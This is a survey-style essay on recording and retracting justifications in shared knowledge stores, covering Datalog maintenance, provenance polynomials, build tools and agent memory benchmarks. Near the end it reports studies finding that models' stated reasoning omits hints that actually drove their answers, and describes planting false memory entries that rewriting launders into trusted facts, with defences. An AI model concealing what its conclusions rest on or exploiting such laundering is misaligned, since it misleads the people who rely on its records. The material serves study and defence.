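Doyle's system already aims for minimal change by relabeling as few entries as possible, and a system that records reasons need not always act on them. In 1990 he and Michael Wellman described a system that used its recorded reasons only when this seemed convenient. Doyle left the question open because nobody had shown whether either approach could fully reproduce the other.

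The alloy store already combines the two views. As Harman would recommend, it keeps a premise such as M, which has no recorded grounds, until somebody objects, but it withdraws a derived entry such as G when its support fails.

### When the reasons are in a file

Harman's worry about clutter concerns what one mind can hold and retrieve. A store can keep its reasons in files that nobody reads until something goes wrong, so a reader who opens E need not see any of them. At four bytes each, 400,000 links take only about 1.6 megabytes. The remaining burden falls on the writers, who must identify what they relied on every time they write, although nobody will ever need most of these records.

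Gärdenfors's argument that people rarely withdraw a justification is weaker for a store with long chains of inference. Suppose one premise in a hundred eventually turns out to be wrong, independently of the others, and every entry has only one justification. An entry that rests on 16 premises has a 15% chance of losing its support at some point. An entry ten steps up that rests on 1,024 separate premises is almost certain to lose it. Entries are safer if they share premises or have several justifications, but a low error rate among premises does not by itself keep most derived entries justified.

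Written records also bring the two views closer together. Harman allows people to keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Anyone who reads G's record after the retraction can see that its only recorded reason includes a corrupt table, so by Harman's principle, too, they should stop relying on that reason. They may still keep G if they have another reason for it.

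An entry may have gained such a reason through use. Suppose 200 loads of alloy K have come out of furnace program 3 intact. If one load in 50 melted, the chance of 200 intact loads in a row would be less than 2%, so the runs are good evidence that the program is safe. A reader can record them as a new premise that separately justifies E. If the firm then loses both tables, C and D go OUT, but E stays IN. The runs do not support C.

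Only uses that could have revealed a mistake count as new reasons to believe E. A thousand readers may have opened E or based plans on it without testing it, and a furnace operator may have failed to report the loads that melted. People gain new reasons for old beliefs without noticing, but a store gains them only when somebody writes them down. The writers must therefore record successful runs too, because a program that finds only the two failed tables will withdraw E however well it has worked. This is Feldman's objection to Harman, applied to written records.

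Withdrawing G leaves open whether it is true, and the store can keep the entry with a warning if removing it would be too drastic. The right choice depends on the consequences of each mistake. If the firm withdraws a true G, somebody has to compare C with H, which takes a minute and restores G with a better justification. If the firm keeps serving a false G, somebody may put a part made of the wrong alloy into a machine.

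## How do databases and build tools update what depends on a change?

Databases and build tools store results computed from data that later changes. A shop's database may keep last month's sales by region to avoid adding up the receipts again, and a software company keeps compiled programs alongside their source code. When a receipt or a source file changes, some stored results become wrong. Recomputing all of them would fix this, but it can take an hour to correct one figure. Engineers have therefore developed ways to update only the affected results, and have timed them on stores with hundreds of millions of entries.

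Database researchers call a stored query result a materialised view. They have tested many of the methods below on Datalog, a language of if-then rules. A Datalog system applies its rules to the given facts until nothing new follows, then stores every consequence. The given facts correspond to the alloy store's premises and the consequences to its derived entries. Users can normally delete only given facts. Motik, Nenov and colleagues explain in *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited* that deleting a derived fact has no single agreed meaning. The firm faced this problem when it had to choose between M, F and the tables.

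### Counting derivations

*Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes a method that stores, with each derived fact, the number of ways the system currently derives it. In the alloy store, C has a count of 2, one for each table, and D, E and G each have a count of 1. When the firm retracts A, C's count falls to 1 and G's falls to 0. The system deletes G but keeps C, so the update stops without examining D or E. If the firm then retracts B, C's count falls to 0, and the system deletes C, D and E.

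The same rule works for ordinary database tables. If fifty customers live in Leeds, a view that lists each customer city once should drop Leeds only when the last of them leaves. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Incremental View Maintenance* describes this treatment of duplicates.

Counting fails when support is circular, because the count includes justifications that lead back to the entry itself. Suppose a reader has recorded {D, M} as a further justification for C, which raises C's count to 3. After the firm retracts both tables, C's count is still 1 because D supports C, and D's count is also 1 because C supports D. The system keeps both, although neither has any support from a premise.

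One remedy is to keep a separate count for each round of rule application. C gets a count of 2 from the tables in round 1, D is derived from C in round 2, and D adds support for C in round 3. Once both tables are gone, C has no derivation in round 1, so D has none in round 2 and C has none in round 3. This method gives the right answer, but it must store a list of counts for every fact.

### Delete first or check first

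Gupta and colleagues proposed another method for circular rules, called delete and rederive, which stores no counts. When the firm retracts A, the system withdraws everything that could depend on it: C, D, E and G. It then restores any withdrawn entry that still follows from what remains. C follows from B, so the system restores C, and then D and E. G has no other derivation, so it remains withdrawn.

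Delete and rederive resembles the clearing and restoring passes of a justification-based system, but it doesn't record which support is current, so it withdraws C even if C's current support was table T.

Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2015), in *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation*, proposed checking whether a doubtful entry has other support before deleting it. Their backward/forward method searches backwards through the rules for anything else that could support the entry, then works forwards from the premises to see which of these candidates hold. For C, the backward search finds B, which is still a premise, so C stays and the system never checks D or E. The method finds no other support for G and deletes it. A circular justification alone cannot keep an entry. If both tables are gone, the backward search goes from C to D and back to C, but the forward search has no premise from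 which to derive either.

Motik and colleagues compared the methods on several large collections of facts. UOBM is an artificial data set about 1,000 universities with 255 million given facts, and LUBM is a simpler one with 134 million. Claros-LE combines 19 million facts about museum collections with some deliberately difficult rules. The table gives running times in seconds:

| Data set | Given facts deleted | Recompute everything | Delete and rederive | Backward/forward |
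|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 5,000 | 102 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LUBM | 10 million | 100 | 128 | 102 |
| UOBM | 100 | 3,482 | 8,798 | 5.4 |
| UOBM | 17 million | 3,903 | 8,934 | 989 |
| Claros-LE | 7,500 | 4,855 | 7,419 | 19.5 |
| Claros-LE | 10,000 | 5,621 | 7,558 | 3,907 |

On the UOBM benchmark, deleting 100 given facts invalidated only 160 derived ones. The delete-and-rederive algorithm nevertheless withdrew 1.8 billion facts and then restored almost all of them, which took more than twice as long as recomputing everything from scratch.

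The difficulty on UOBM comes from relations such as "has the same home town as". This relation works in both directions and passes along chains, so 1,000 people from one town produce a million facts, which the system can derive in about a billion ways. If someone deletes one link, delete and rederive withdraws all the group's facts and rebuilds them. The backward/forward method can often find another route between the two people immediately. But if one person has left the group, the method has to rule out every route, which takes about as much work as recomputing. That happened between the last two rows of the table, when the larger deletion removed one member from a group in Claros-LE.

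G could cause the same trouble in the alloy store. If the firm treats "can replace" as a relation that passes along chains, 100 interchangeable alloys produce 10,000 entries. The firm would do better to record a family of alloys once and list its members. *Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs* (2018) instead handles awkward groups of rules with specialised procedures that plug into the general method.

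When two names refer to the same thing, a system can store facts under only one of them. This saves space but complicates retraction, because deleting a fact can force the system to add others. *Combining Rewriting and Incremental Materialisation Maintenance for Datalog Programs with Equality* (Motik, Nenov and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which five stored facts represent 14. Deleting one given fact invalidates two equalities, and the system then has to store eight.

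### Keeping counts where they are safe

Both delete-and-rederive and the backward/forward method search for derivations by running rules backwards, which can take much longer than running them forwards. Suppose 1,000 people each belong to one large club and to a small club of their own, and a rule links any two clubs that share a member. Running the rule forwards derives all the links in a few thousand steps. Then everyone leaves their small club. To check whether the large club is still linked to one of the small clubs, the system may go through all 1,000 members of the large club before finding that none belongs to the small one. Doing this for every small club takes a million steps.

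Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, avoid most of these searches by keeping two counts for each fact, one of derivations that cannot be part of a loop and one of derivations that might be. If the loop-free count is above zero, the fact still holds and the system does not withdraw it. The system checks the other count only after it has finished withdrawing facts.

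Suppose the alloy store contains the circular justification {D, M} for C. C has a loop-free count of 2, from the tables, and a possible-loop count of 1, from D. Retracting A lowers the loop-free count to 1, so C stays and the update goes no further. Retracting B lowers it to 0, so the system withdraws C. D loses its only derivation, so the system withdraws it too, which lowers C's possible-loop count to 0. Both counts are now 0 for C and for D, so the system restores neither.

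On a test that lists paths through a network, these counts cut the time for deleting 1,000 facts from 28 minutes to about 10 seconds. A version of the backward/forward method that keeps only the loop-free count took about four minutes on the same test, but on the other data sets it was faster on average than delete and rederive with counts. No method was fastest on every data set. Keeping both counts added at most 7% to the time needed to compute everything from scratch.

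These results matter to a shared store mainly because of the work each unnecessary withdrawal would create. A Datalog system can withdraw a billion facts and rederive them in a couple of hours. In a store without recorded justifications, a language model would have to redo the inference behind every withdrawn entry before anyone could decide whether to restore it. If the justifications are recorded, a program can read them to check for other support, without running rules backwards.

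### An expression for each entry

The methods so far determine whether a fact stays. In 2007, Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen proposed that a database should instead attach a provenance polynomial to each result, an algebraic expression that shows how the result was derived. Each given fact gets a variable. The database multiplies the expressions of facts that are used together in a derivation and adds the expressions of alternative derivations.

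In the alloy store, C has the expression a + b, because either table is enough. D needs C and M, so it has (a + b)·m, and E has (a + b)·m·f. G has a·h. To retract table S, the program sets a to 0. E becomes b·m·f, which is not zero, so E still has support. G becomes 0 and loses its support.

Multiplying out E's expression gives a·m·f + b·m·f. The two terms are the two environments in E's label in an assumption-based system. The polynomial can contain more than the label does. Suppose a reader divides D's 500 by C's 640 and records that alloy K's process limit is 78% of its melting point. This new entry rests on both C and D, so its expression is (a + b)·(a + b)·m, or a²m + 2abm + b²m. The table compares this with three simpler records:

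| Record | For the 78% entry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance polynomial | a²m + 2abm + b²m | the steps in between |
| Why-provenance | {A, M}; {A, B, M}; {B, M} | how many derivations use each set, and how often each uses a premise |
| Assumption-based label | {A, M}; {B, M} | also the sets that contain a smaller sufficient set |
| Lineage | {A, B, M} | also which premises are sufficient together |

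The term 2abm means that two derivations use both tables, one for C and the other for D. Why-provenance lists the premises of each derivation without counting how often a combination occurs. Lineage merges all the premises into one set, so it cannot show whether the entry survives the loss of table S. Retraction alone requires only the label, not the extra detail in the polynomial.

The extra detail also makes it possible to count an entry's complete derivations by setting every variable to 1, which gives 2 for E and 4 for the 78% entry. The expression can also be used to calculate how long an entry would take to verify, by replacing "or" with the smaller of two times and "and" with their sum. If checking table S takes 10 minutes, table T 30, the margin 60 and the furnace program 20, verifying E takes 10 + 60 + 20 = 90 minutes. If table S is retracted, the time rises to 110 minutes.

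Like labels, polynomials grow quickly when a program multiplies them out. The twenty-step conclusion with two sources per step has over a million terms when expanded, but its unexpanded form, (a₁ + b₁)·(a₂ + b₂)·…, has only 40 variables. Storing the unexpanded form amounts to storing the justifications. Circular support makes the expanded expression infinite. With the justification {D, M}, C equals a + b plus its own expression times m², which expands to (a + b)·(1 + m² + m⁴ + …). Setting a and b to 0 makes the series 0, so the loop alone cannot support C.

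### Build tools and observed dependencies

A build tool such as Make produces a program by running commands that turn some files into others. Andrey Mokhov, Neil Mitchell and Simon Peyton Jones compared such tools in *Build Systems à la Carte* (2018) and counted Excel as one, since it recalculates cells when others change. They call a build minimal if it runs each task at most once and runs only tasks that depend, directly or through others, on an input that has changed.

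The tool can meet this standard only if it has the right dependencies. In Make, the programmer usually declares them by listing the files that each output needs. If the programmer lists D for E but forgets F, Make will not rebuild E when someone raises furnace program 3's peak from 480 °C to 510 °C, and E will still describe the program as safe. Listing H, which E does not need, would do less harm, because Make would only rebuild E more often than necessary.

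Some dependencies are unknown until the task runs. A rule for C might be "use table S if it lists alloy K, and otherwise table T", so the tool finds out whether it needs table T only after reading table S. Other build tools therefore find dependencies by recording which files a command opens. The record includes F even if the author forgot about it.

Observing which files a command opens also leaves gaps. If a command opens table S to read one row, the tool records a dependency on the whole table. If a command opens both tables, the tool cannot tell whether it needed both or only one. The output can also depend on a file that does not exist. A compiler may look for a file in one folder, fail to find it, and take another version from a second folder. If somebody later adds the file to the first folder, the output should change, but a tool that recorded only successful reads won't rebuild it.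 Doyle's system would record this dependency on an absence in an out-list.

### Stopping when nothing has changed

Build tools can also stop an update partway through with a technique called early cutoff. If a rebuilt item is identical to the old one, the tool doesn't rebuild the items that depend on it. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the source file but usually not the compiled code, so the tool can stop after compiling. Make would normally continue because it compares modification times, and the newly compiled file is more recent. Tools with early cutoff usually compare short fingerprints calculated from the contents.

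Suppose the publisher of table S issues a new edition in which only alloy J's figure has changed. The tool reads alloy K's row again, gets 640 °C, and leaves C, D, E and G alone. The cutoff can also come later. Suppose both tables change their figure for alloy K to 643 °C, and the firm rounds its process limits down to the nearest ten. D becomes 503, which rounds to 500 as before, so the tool doesn't need to recompute E. It does have to recompute G, which uses the melting point directly.

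Counting stops an update when an entry has lost a source but still has other support, while early cutoff stops it when a rebuild leaves the entry's content unchanged. Build tools normally have one recipe for each output, so the build fails if a required file disappears, whereas a database may have another way to derive the same entry. A shared store could use both rules, checking for other support when an entry loses a source and comparing the entry's new content with the old when a source is revised.

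Some build tools also store old results with the fingerprints of their inputs. If someone restores an earlier version of a file, the tool can fetch the matching output without running the command again. Colleagues can share these results over a network, so only one of them has to run the command. Similarly, a truth maintenance system keeps G's justification while G is OUT, so it can bring G back IN without repeating the inference.

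### What the records cost and what they assume

Databases rarely keep all their justifications. Motik and colleagues judge that truth maintenance systems need too much space and time for large data sets, and their later comparison found that derivations often outnumber derived facts by orders of magnitude. Claros-LE had 12.9 billion derivations for 534 million facts, or about 24 per fact. Recording a derivation that combines two facts takes at least three four-byte numbers, so the full list would need about 155 gigabytes, compared with 6.4 gigabytes for the facts stored the same way.

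This objection is weak for a store that people and language models write. A Datalog system applies its rules in every possible way, so it finds every route through a group of people from the same town. People and models record only the inferences they make, and few will justify the same entry twenty-four times, so the list of justifications stays short.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. In a database, the program that applies a rule can record exactly which facts it used, because it has just matched them. Datalog rules and most build commands are also deterministic, so running them again on the same inputs gives the same result. If a compiler instead writes the current time into every file it produces, each rebuild looks like a change and early cutoff never applies. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts deterministic rebuilding with agent memories, where a language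 model does the rebuilding and may not derive the right value again.

A shared store can copy part of the database's bookkeeping. The program that serves entries can log every entry a reader opens in a session before writing, much as a build tool logs files. But if whoever wrote D opened five entries and used only C and M, the log gives D three false links, and retracting any of those three entries would needlessly withdraw D. The log also misses anything the reader already knew. G may rest on its writer's belief about how close two melting points must be for a safe swap, which no entry in the store contains.

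## Can language models record what their conclusions rest on?

A rule engine can log its premises exactly because it has just matched them. A language model produces a conclusion from its whole context and whatever it learned in training, and it leaves no list of the entries that mattered, so something else has to supply that list.

Several systems that repair agent memories do not address this difficulty. MemTX and MEMOREPAIR expect agents to declare their links, and *PACMI* leaves recovering links from raw text to future work.

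### Three ways to capture a link

The safest method, borrowed from build tools, is a log that links each new entry to everything its writer had open. Some of these links are false, so the store withdraws entries needlessly, and it does so more often with each step away from the premises. Suppose each writer opens ten entries and uses two, and one premise in a hundred turns out to be wrong. An entry three steps above its premises depends on 8 of them, so it has about an 8% chance of losing its support. The log links it to as many as 1,000, so the store will almost certainly withdraw it.

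A more detailed log helps. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes agents that store the identifiers of the memories, claims and observations they handle at each step. A program turns these identifiers into links without any inference by a model. This works only where an agent handles records through a structured interface, and the project does not try to recover links that appear only in ordinary text.

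The store can instead prompt the writer to list what it used. This gives shorter lists, but the writer may leave something out. It is also the only method that can easily group entries into justifications, since the writer can report that either table is enough for C but that D needs both C and M.

Finally, a model can read finished entries later and propose links between them. A firm whose existing store doesn't record these links has little choice but to do this. However, a later reader can only work out what could support an entry. If two entries give a process limit of 500 °C, nothing in E shows which of them its writer read. Recovering links from text is also hard at any stage. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a system called StateGraph looked for dependencies in 50 test cases, and its candidates included only 62.5% of the true links. If it missed links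 independently, it would find all three links of a three-step chain only about a quarter of the time.

### Recording the link while it is in view

The best evidence on links that writers report comes from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a memory called Tether and a benchmark, FALLOUT, to test it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to verify a software library, grouse v2, and pastes a document stating that the library uses a model, aspen v3, which was signed with the key onyx v4. All three items pass, and the assistant's memory records the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that onyx v4 has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. The memory shows that grouse v2 passed, which was true at the time, but nothing in the request, the record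 or the mention of the revocation connects the library to the key.

Wang and colleagues argue that derivation is local because, when the assistant reaches a verdict, the things it rests on are in view. The user has just pasted them or the assistant has just retrieved them. Invalidation is not local, because by the time the key fails, the verdicts that rest on it are long out of view. A store should therefore record the links when the assistant reaches the verdict and follow them later.

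They also show why a cleverer reader would not solve the problem. Suppose two stores are identical except that one records the failure of onyx v4. If the assistant's search for grouse v2 returns the same records from both, none about onyx, it must act the same way in both cases, so it will make the wrong decision about publishing in one of them. It can avoid this only by running the verification again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

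Tether makes two changes to an ordinary memory of separate facts. After each session, a model reads the transcript and about ten retrieved records and writes new ones. Tether adds one paragraph to the model's instructions, asking it to list, with each verdict, the exact versions that the verdict depends on. It also adds a program that follows these links through the whole store before serving a record. If anything that a passing verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, is unsettled or has a newer version on record, the program serves the verdict as "not established". It never shows the links to the assistant.

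These links form a single list in which every member is necessary. That suits FALLOUT, where an item passes only if everything beneath it passes. In the alloy store, Tether would withdraw C when table S failed, even though table T still supports C. The experiments therefore test whether a model can report links, but not whether it can report which links belong together.

### What the links achieved

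FALLOUT generates simulated histories about software, research data and manufacturing. Each failure arrives at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and the notice names only the item that failed. A verification tool reports whether an item passes, never why. The main test has 60 histories and 2,903 publishing decisions, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played the user, the memory writer and the assistant. Every memory system worked from the same recorded conversations. The table covers items whose own record was sound but which rested on something that had failed:

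| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (verify everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Global flush | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| Same facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |

The assistant published 844 of 1,364 failing items with facts alone and 4 with Tether. With facts alone, the share it published rose from 55% one step from the failure to 71% at three or more steps. When it relied on a stale record and its window contained nothing about the failure, it published 645 of 657 items. When the window contained a mention of the failure, it still published 199 of 318, so it often failed to connect the failure to the record.

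Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. The assistant rechecked more than nine in ten of the items whose support had failed and only about one in seven of those that no failure had touched. Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still good, in every case because something they rested on had a newer version. Passing a new check does not clear this trigger, so the same unnecessary check recurs each time someone needs the item.

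Global flush is a crude alternative to Tether that responds to any failure by withdrawing every earlier passing verdict. It was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks, because the assistant rechecked almost every unaffected item. The test favours flushing because its failures come late and close together. In a store where something fails every week, flushing would need nearly as many checks as verifying everything.

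The other three systems do not record what a verdict rests on. Mem0 extracts separate facts and updates them, and the assistant trusted these facts and often published failing items. A-Mem links notes that are related in meaning, and the text it supplied named the failed item in more than 99% of the affected cases. The assistant treated these notes as background and rechecked most items, so it was fairly safe but saved few checks. Graphiti marks a fact as outdated when a newer fact contradicts it, but a revoked key does not contradict an old statement that a library passed. Graphiti also lost some notices because it stores facts as relations between two things, and 56 of 240 failures produced no fact about the failed item.

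More context helped less than links did. When Wang and colleagues let both the writer and the assistant read the entire store, which made the memory section eight times as long, the assistant without links still published 25% of the failing items downstream. Adding links made the store only about 12% larger, though writing them raised the writer's token use by 21%.

Showing the links to the assistant made the results worse. In one variant, the program withdrew nothing and instead gave the assistant the records that each verdict rested on, about six per request. The assistant ran fewer checks, but it published 2.6% of the failing items, compared with 0.3%, and read 55% more tokens. An assistant trying to finish a publishing task sometimes overlooks a link, which a program that follows links never does. A store for readers with short contexts should therefore act on its links before serving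 an entry.

Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security notices for the Go programming language over real library versions. Tether's writer recovered 332 of 334 dependencies from the pasted files. When the user forwarded a notice and asked for a recheck, Tether published no failing items downstream, while the memory without links published 62% of them. When the user only mentioned the notice, both memories published about two thirds of the items that the notice directly affected, because the writers rarely marked them as failing. Tether still published no failing items downstream, but only because a newer version was on record. Without that trigger, it published 54% of them.

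### What happens when links are missing

In the main test, the relations arrived in the same message as the request to verify. The writer had only to copy them, and it recovered 99.8%. Real records are less tidy, so Wang and colleagues generated 20 more histories in which some relations arrived in a separate session, either one verification session before the verdict or two after it. Link recall, the share of true dependencies that the writer recorded, fell sharply:

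| When the relation was stated | Link recall | Tether | A-Mem | Graphiti | Facts without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 1.000 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 57.5% |
| Before it | 0.840 | 9.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 58.9% |
| After it | 0.658 | 22.1% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 62.5% |

The last four columns give the share of failing items published when the failure lay upstream. Tether remained much safer than facts without links, but A-Mem and Graphiti were safer still here because the assistant checked 92% to 96% of the items when using them. When told to rely on its memory, the assistant published 37% of the failing items with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. For an assistant that must not make a single mistake, Wang and colleagues recommend verifying everything whenever links may be incomplete.

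The missing links account for almost all the failing items that the assistant published. It published 1 of 370 failing items when the recorded chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Replacing the recorded links with the true ones reduced the overall rate from 9.1% to 0.2%.

Links went missing when the writer did not have the relevant record in view, or when it could see an old verdict but did not update it. When the relation came before the verdict, the writer recorded all 274 links whose relation was among its retrieved records and none of the 52 whose relation was not. When the relation came afterwards, the writer had to add the link to an old verdict. It did so for 162 of the 236 links where the verdict was in view and for none of the 21 where it was not. In the other 74 cases where the verdict was in view, it usually filed the relation as a separate fact and left the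 verdict unchanged. It was instructed to update a record when something changed the record's standing, which a new relation does not do. Searching for likely premises at writing time and explicitly asking the writer to link late relations might recover many of the missing links, but nobody has tested this.

Weaker writers also fail to record some of the failures themselves. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, as both writer and assistant, 30% of the failing items downstream got through. About half of them lacked a link, and the rest had complete links to something whose failure the writer had never recorded. Qwen missed 22% of the failures that a user mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna. With Qwen as the writer, Tether was also less safe than plain facts on the failed items themselves (24% against 9%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recorded 99.5% of the links and let through only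 0.6%.

Wang and colleagues also deleted recorded links at random. Deleting 5%, 10% and 20% of them raised unsafe publications from 0.3% to 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% respectively. These rates follow almost exactly from the chance that a chain is incomplete, because an incomplete chain is about as bad for the assistant as having no links. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is incomplete with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. At p = 10%, a chain of three links is incomplete 27% of the time and a chain of ten 65%. Adding false links did much less harm. One false link for every five recorded ones raised checks on unaffected items from 0.15 to 0.30 per item and did not change safety.

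A writer in doubt should therefore include the link, provided that rechecking is easy. This advice has limits in a store of concepts, where somebody may have to rethink an entry that is withdrawn. Recording is also easy in FALLOUT because every relation in its histories is written in a plain sentence, such as "Service heron v2 is signed with key kestrel v1", so the writer never has to work out what an idea depends on.

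### Turning conversation into updates

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a harder kind of text, long conversations. Its program checks whether the next thing a model says still rests on claims that nobody has withdrawn. A language model, the Interpreter, assigns each utterance to one or more of eight operations, such as observing, proposing a hypothesis, supporting, undermining and revising. An ordinary program then updates a map of which claims rest on which others. To check a statement, the program traces the chain of claims that support it and rejects the statement if any of them has been withdrawn.

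The Interpreter did very well at noticing when new information replaced old. On ReviseQA, a benchmark that changes the premises of a logic problem seven times, GPT-4o removed the outdated premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps where doing so affected the conclusion. On a stream of numbered facts in which newer facts replace older ones, its map agreed almost perfectly with one built from the benchmark's own annotations. In both cases, the text stated each change outright.

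Ordinary conversation was harder. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers trace a system failure, and compared each model's labels with their own. Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations for 63% of the turns when it could also see the current map, and GPT-4o for 52%. At the four turns where somebody abandoned an idea or reversed a cause, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30% and GPT-4o 50%. Two small open models labelled about 30% of all turns correctly. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and the conversation is short, so newer models may do much better. Still, errors at those four turns are a particular problem, because accurate records matter most when somebody changes their mind.

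The retraction test used links supplied in advance. With them, the program found every affected step in all 64 scenarios from a set of investigation files, while a search that looked only one step ahead did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain and was asked directly what would no longer hold, so models can follow explicit links when that is the whole task. When given the full file of about 51,000 tokens, it made mistakes in three scenarios.

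The map also treats extra evidence as an extra requirement. When a speaker supports a claim, the program adds the new evidence to the claim's list, and the claim counts as grounded only while everything on the list stands. Suppose one speaker backed C with table S and another added table T. The program would reject C if either table were lost, so the added support would make C more fragile. Recording {S} and {T} as separate justifications avoids this, but then the Interpreter has to decide whether each new piece of support is an alternative to the old ones or a further requirement. He and colleagues did not ask it to do this.

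### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Experiments on models' reasoning give grounds for doubting a model's own list of its premises. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a shared store, an unmentioned hint corresponds to an entry that the writer relied on but left out of its justification.

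In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, without giving them hints. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it in only 0.04%.

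The hint experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a store, because a model can adopt a hinted answer without any working, and nobody had asked the models to list their sources. The evaluation group METR (2025) repeated the experiment with clues that a model could use only by working through them, and found that the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the clue. By that standard, a store's records should be better for D, which needs a subtraction, than for G, which needs only an impression that two melting points are close. All these models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

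A justification has to name entries that support the conclusion, even if the model reached the conclusion some other way. Suppose the writer of D first guessed 500 °C from a half-remembered handbook and then cited C and M. The citation would be a poor account of the writer's reasoning, but C and M do give 500 °C, so D has good support and should be retracted if either of them is. The store can test this support without knowing how the writer reasoned, by giving a fresh reader only C, M and D and asking whether D follows. If the reader cannot get from C and M to D, the writer has omitted a premise or made a mistake.

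The test catches a missing premise only if the fresh reader doesn't already assume it. Another copy of the model that wrote G probably makes the same assumption about how close two melting points need to be, and would approve the step even though the store contains no such rule. The reader should therefore be told to list every assumption the step needs beyond the entries supplied, and the store should record those assumptions as premises.

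Another approach is to remove entries from the writer's context one at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. This measures influence directly and requires a model call for each entry, but it misses cases where either of two entries would support the conclusion. If a writer derives C with tables S and T open, and either table is enough to support C, removing one at a time never changes the conclusion, so C appears to rest on neither. Detecting this would require removing entries in combination, and ten open entries have 1,023 combinations. Uncited influence is a larger problem for definitions than for facts, because a definition can affect how a reader understands everything else.

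### Provenance that rewriting removes

Even an accurate link may later be lost. Memory products save space by rewriting conversations into short facts, and *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) showed that this rewriting can remove both the source and any expressed doubt. Kwon tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations in which someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, has been promoted to administrator. Her access is later reduced in a session that neither product processes. In all four of these conversations, both products kept the promotion as a definite fact. An assistant that controlled access then approved 69% of later requests using mem0's record and 75% using LangMem's, although Alice was entitled to none of them. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated the record and the assistant approved none of the requests.

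To find out what the assistant was responding to, Kwon gave five models the same false claim in different wordings. Attributing the claim to an unnamed user had a substantial effect on only one model, Claude Haiku, a very small effect on another and none on the other three. A forged label attributing it to an official system had no effect on any of them. Expressing doubt about the claim had a much larger effect. The models approved 81% of requests when the record stated the claim flatly and between 0% and 40% when it read "Alice is probably an admin".

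Adding warnings to the record worked badly. Some models ignored a note that the record was unverified, and an explicit instruction to distrust it made every model refuse to decide, even when the record was correct. With an independent directory to consult, the three models tested made no wrong decisions and referred none to a human. A single researcher constructed these small scenarios, and the directory was always right, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. Models give more weight to how an entry is phrased than to where it came from. As with Tether's links, a program that acts on an entry's provenance will be more reliable than a model that is only told about it.

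The same mechanism helps anyone who plants a false entry, because rewriting turns an untrusted remark into what looks like an ordinary fact. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence in which the platform, rather than the model that rewrites the text, keeps the provenance. Each memory carries its source, its level of trust, its rewriting history and whether it derives from outside material. A gate checks these fields before the agent takes a risky action. The defence is meant to ensure that rewriting never gives a claim more authority than its source had.

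A shared store can apply the principle by having a program record who wrote each entry, when, and which entries the writer had open. Text inside an entry cannot change those fields, so an entry cannot gain official status by claiming it. Only the writer can supply justifications, but the program can reject citations to entries the writer never opened. A dishonest writer could still open sound entries and cite them for a conclusion they don't support, so a fresh reader must also check whether the conclusion follows. The program can also keep the original remark beside the rewritten one. None of these measures shows that the source itself was right.

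### Two justifications with one hidden origin

Lost provenance can also make one source look like two independent ones, as when two readers paraphrase the same handbook without naming it. If one paraphrase is found to be faulty, a truth maintenance system keeps the conclusion because the other paraphrase still supports it, even though both have the same fault. A cruder method that withdraws every conclusion depending on the faulty paraphrase would do better here.

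The danger depends on how often sources share an origin. Suppose each table is unreliable with probability 0.1 and there is a 20% chance that both came from one handbook. Both are then unreliable with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. Once the firm learns that table S is unreliable, the chance that table T is also unreliable rises to 28%, compared with 10% if the tables were certainly independent. So when a premise fails because its source was bad, the store should keep C but flag table T so that somebody checks where it came from.

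Shared mistakes are the best clue that two sources have a common origin. Scholars use them to trace the ancestry of old manuscripts, because two scribes may copy the same correct reading from different places but rarely make the same error independently. If table T repeats the wrong figures that table S gives for three other alloys, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third. When somebody retracts a source, a program can make this comparison before it uses another source to restore a conclusion.

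Conclusions from different language models can share an origin, because the models learn from overlapping text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model that confirms a step therefore adds less evidence than a second measurement would, and a second run of the same model adds even less.

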